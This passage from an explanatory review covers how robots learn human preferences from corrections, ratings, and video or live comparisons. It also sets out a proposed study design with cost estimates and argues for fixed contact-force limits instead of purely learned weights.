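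The researchers expected people to trust the competent robot and correct it later, but people corrected it earlier. When its motion was legible, they stepped in with an average of 16% of the path left, compared with 4% for the less competent robot. They corrected 10% of the competent robot's placements that would have succeeded without help, compared with 2% for the other robot. They also left more of the less competent robot's failures uncorrected (11% against 3%). Legibility had no significant effect on how accurately people judged whether a correction was necessary.

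The researchers suggest that people expect more of a robot that usually succeeds. If so, people who want the same thing may correct the same motion differently because of what the robot did earlier. A program that treats each correction only as a judgement of the motion would then learn different weights from these people's corrections.

How far an engineer can treat silence as approval also depends on how often the robot fails. The rates above imply that about a quarter of the less competent robot's uncorrected placements would have been failures, compared with about 1% for the competent robot. The paper instead reports 4% and 7%, respectively, and advises engineers to be more wary of silence when a robot is competent. Those figures conflict with its other results, which suggest being more wary when a robot is less competent.

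Each shape in this task had a correct hole, but someone who merely feels uneasy about a robot's speed may be less sure that they should step in.

#### Learning from the moment people step in

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) analysed corrections by 120 people in the shape-placing task. A program that tracked seven features of the arm's motion was better at predicting when people would step in than one that tracked only the path's efficiency. No single feature made a large difference.

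Timing also helped the program identify early which hole the person had in mind. Combining timing with the position and direction of the person's first push worked better than using either alone, unless the analysis included corrections in the last tenth of the movement. Once people had let go of the arm, timing added nothing, because they usually left it very close to the right hole. None of the seven features measured the arm's speed, jerk or distance from the person, so the study doesn't show whether these prompt people to correct the arm.

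Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, turn each correction into many pairwise comparisons without asking the person any questions. If the woman in the armchair pushes the robot aside when it is 60 cm from her knees, the program counts the path she pushed it onto as better than the path the robot had planned. It also counts each moment of the approach before her push as worse than the moment before it.

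The researchers tested this on 876 corrections from the same 120 people. Comparisons from before the push predicted, to within about a second on average, when people would step in. Comparisons from after the push were better at identifying the intended hole. Using both worked about as well for people whose corrections the program hadn't seen. But the researchers have not yet used the learned rewards to change how a robot moves.

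An approach also doesn't always get steadily worse until someone steps in. *MILE* (2025), which describes another method for learning from interventions, notes that people may wait until a robot goes wrong before stepping in, as long as they can still put things right. That method also assumes people know how the robot will behave, which seems unlikely for someone meeting it for the first time.

### Reactions and predicted ratings

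People sometimes react to a robot's motion without deciding to step in. Trained coders can spot a startle fairly reliably, and people in the hallway experiment walked differently around robots even when their ratings didn't differ. A program could count a startle as evidence against the motion that caused it, but a calm reaction is only weak evidence in its favour.

A program can also learn to predict people's ratings, so that the robot doesn't have to keep asking for them. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* (Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues, 2026) used data from 60 people who followed a robot through a warehouse in virtual reality. The simulation paused at random intervals so that they could rate how competent the robot was and how clear its intentions were. Each of the 2,964 samples includes the eight seconds of motion before a pause, and collecting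 them took months.

The researchers decided by hand which variables affect which, and a program then learned the probabilities from the data. In their model, the way the robot turns and moves relative to its goal affects how people rate both its competence and the clarity of its intentions. When the model predicted whether people whose data it had not seen would give high or low ratings, it was right 84% of the time for competence and 79% of the time for clarity. This was two to three percentage points better than an earlier model that also used facial features.

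When the predicted competence rating is low, the program searches for a small change in the robot's motion that should make a high rating at least 90% likely. The search relies on the researchers' assumptions about cause and effect, and the model leaves out walls and other pedestrians. One of the 20 changed motions they tested sent the robot towards a wall.

To test the changes, the researchers showed 80 people animated maps of the original and changed motions and asked how competent the follower would have thought the robot was. In scenes where the program had correctly predicted a low rating, the average rating rose from 1.96 to 3.59 out of 5. But nobody followed the robot through the virtual warehouse as it made the changed motions, so this shows only that viewers of the maps thought it looked more competent. A competent robot may still make people uncomfortable.

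The results also hint that viewers and followers may judge differently. In ten other scenes, the program had predicted a low rating, but the follower had given the robot 4 or 5. Viewers thought the follower would have given it 2.69 on average. Diehl and colleagues suggest that the program had found additional motions that an average user would want the robot to improve. Alternatively, these motions may have looked worse from above than they felt to the follower. Because the researchers chose scenes where the program and the follower disagreed, the results don't show how common such gaps are.

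### A proposal for combining video and live comparisons

The evidence suggests combining many cheap video comparisons with a smaller number of live ones. The following design is a proposal, and none of the experiments above has tested it:

1. Film a range of deliveries from the armchair, with sound, and ask several hundred people online to compare them in pairs.
2. Have a smaller group of people sit in the armchair, experience some of the same pairs and choose between them.
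3. Fit one model to both sets of answers and estimate how much the weights differ.
4. Check the model's predictions against live choices that the program did not use for fitting.

The model adds one term to the standard formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_l (w_l + s\,d_l)(\phi_l(A)-\phi_l(B))}}$$

As before, φ<sub>*l*</sub> is the value of feature *l*. Its weight is *w<sub>l</sub>* for viewers and *w<sub>l</sub>* + *d<sub>l</sub>* for people in the armchair. The variable *s* is 0 for a video answer and 1 for a live one. In the example where viewers register only a quarter of the closeness, *w* is 0.5 and *d* is 1.5 for that feature.

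The engineer can have the program initially assume that *d* is small for features that viewers probably judge well, such as duration, but it should make no such assumption for closeness. The program can then choose live pairs that differ mainly in closeness, much as Merker and colleagues aim their questions at neglected features.

Guessing shrinks all the weights by the same factor, so the engineer should compare the ratio of the closeness weight to the duration weight in each group instead of the weights themselves. This works only if both groups judge duration equally well.

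#### How many people, and at what cost?

Because people's preferences differ, it is better to recruit more people and ask each of them fewer questions. Suppose the weight for duration is already known. If everyone had the same preferences, about 80 live choices between trajectories A and B would determine the closeness weight to within half a point either way. If people's closeness weights instead had a standard deviation of 1, 800 answers from 20 people would determine the average weight to within about 0.47 either way, and 800 answers from 80 people would determine it to within about 0.27.

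Two of the studies above give an idea of the cost. Diehl and colleagues paid viewers $3 to rate 20 videos in about 15 minutes, and Forsey-Smerek and colleagues paid participants $25 for a session of 70 to 90 minutes. The table assumes similar rates, live sessions of 40 minutes and 60 filmed deliveries that take two minutes each:

| | Video | Live |
|---|---|---|
| People | 300 | 80 |
| Comparisons per person | 10 | 10 |
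| Total comparisons | 3,000 | 800 |
| Payments to participants | $900 | about $1,000 |
| Time with the robot | 2 hours | about 53 hours |

The payments are similar, but the live comparisons need the robot, a room and someone to supervise for more than a week of full-time work.

#### What if the difference isn't stable?

The difference between viewers and people in the room may also vary by robot and task, as it did between the two tasks Tsoi and colleagues used. A difference measured for a small wheeled robot carrying water might not apply to a humanoid carrying a tray.

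She would need a new live sample for each new robot or task, at least at first. After several, she could estimate how much the difference between video and live answers varies. If it hardly varies, a small live check may be enough for the next robot. If it varies so much that the video answers no longer help predict live choices, she should collect only live comparisons for that feature.

Some motions are also too dangerous to compare live. Merker and colleagues used simulated trajectories because running arbitrary ones on a real arm would be unsafe. A safety filter would make live comparisons safe, but people would then see only acceptable behaviour, and reward models trained on such data can overrate behaviour that people reject. Videos can show the dangerous motions, but a correction that the engineer measured on safe deliveries may not hold for them.

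### When to set a fixed limit

Engineers shouldn't learn a property from preferences if no saving of time or effort could justify getting it wrong. In a weighted sum, a large enough advantage can make up for any disadvantage. Suppose a reward function subtracts one point for each second of delay and for every 10 newtons of contact force. To save 20 seconds, the robot would press against someone with almost 200 newtons. A larger weight on force would make this less likely, but a large enough time saving could still outweigh it.

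A fixed limit instead rules out such motions before the robot compares rewards:

$$\text{maximise } R(\xi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(\xi) \le F_{\max}$$

Here *F* is the largest contact force during trajectory ξ, and *F*<sub>max</sub> is the largest force that the engineer allows. Data on collisions and injuries are a better basis for choosing *F*<sub>max</sub> than people's preferences. Viewers can't feel the force, and someone who says they don't mind a hard push can still be hurt by it. An experimenter also couldn't responsibly ask people to compare a harmless push with one that might injure them.

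Other limits can come from people, like the startle-based speed limit that Kirschner and colleagues set for their robot arm. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues mention a method that uses human input to learn limits such as how far a robot may tilt a cup. People can teach the tilt limit from a recording because they can see when the water spills.

Comfort is harder to protect with a fixed limit because people vary so much. To satisfy 80% of people in Gao and colleagues' experiment, the humanoid with its arms out would have had to stop too far away to hand most of them a glass. It therefore makes sense to learn how close each person wants the robot to come, within the limits that prevent injury.

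A limit also doesn't correct a wrong weight. Suppose the robot uses the closeness weight from the video comparisons, and the engineer forbids it to come closer than 60 cm. It will no longer take the shortcut right beside the woman, but on an ordinary delivery it will pass her at 60 cm instead of the 80 cm she would prefer, because its reward function still favours getting as close as the limit allows.
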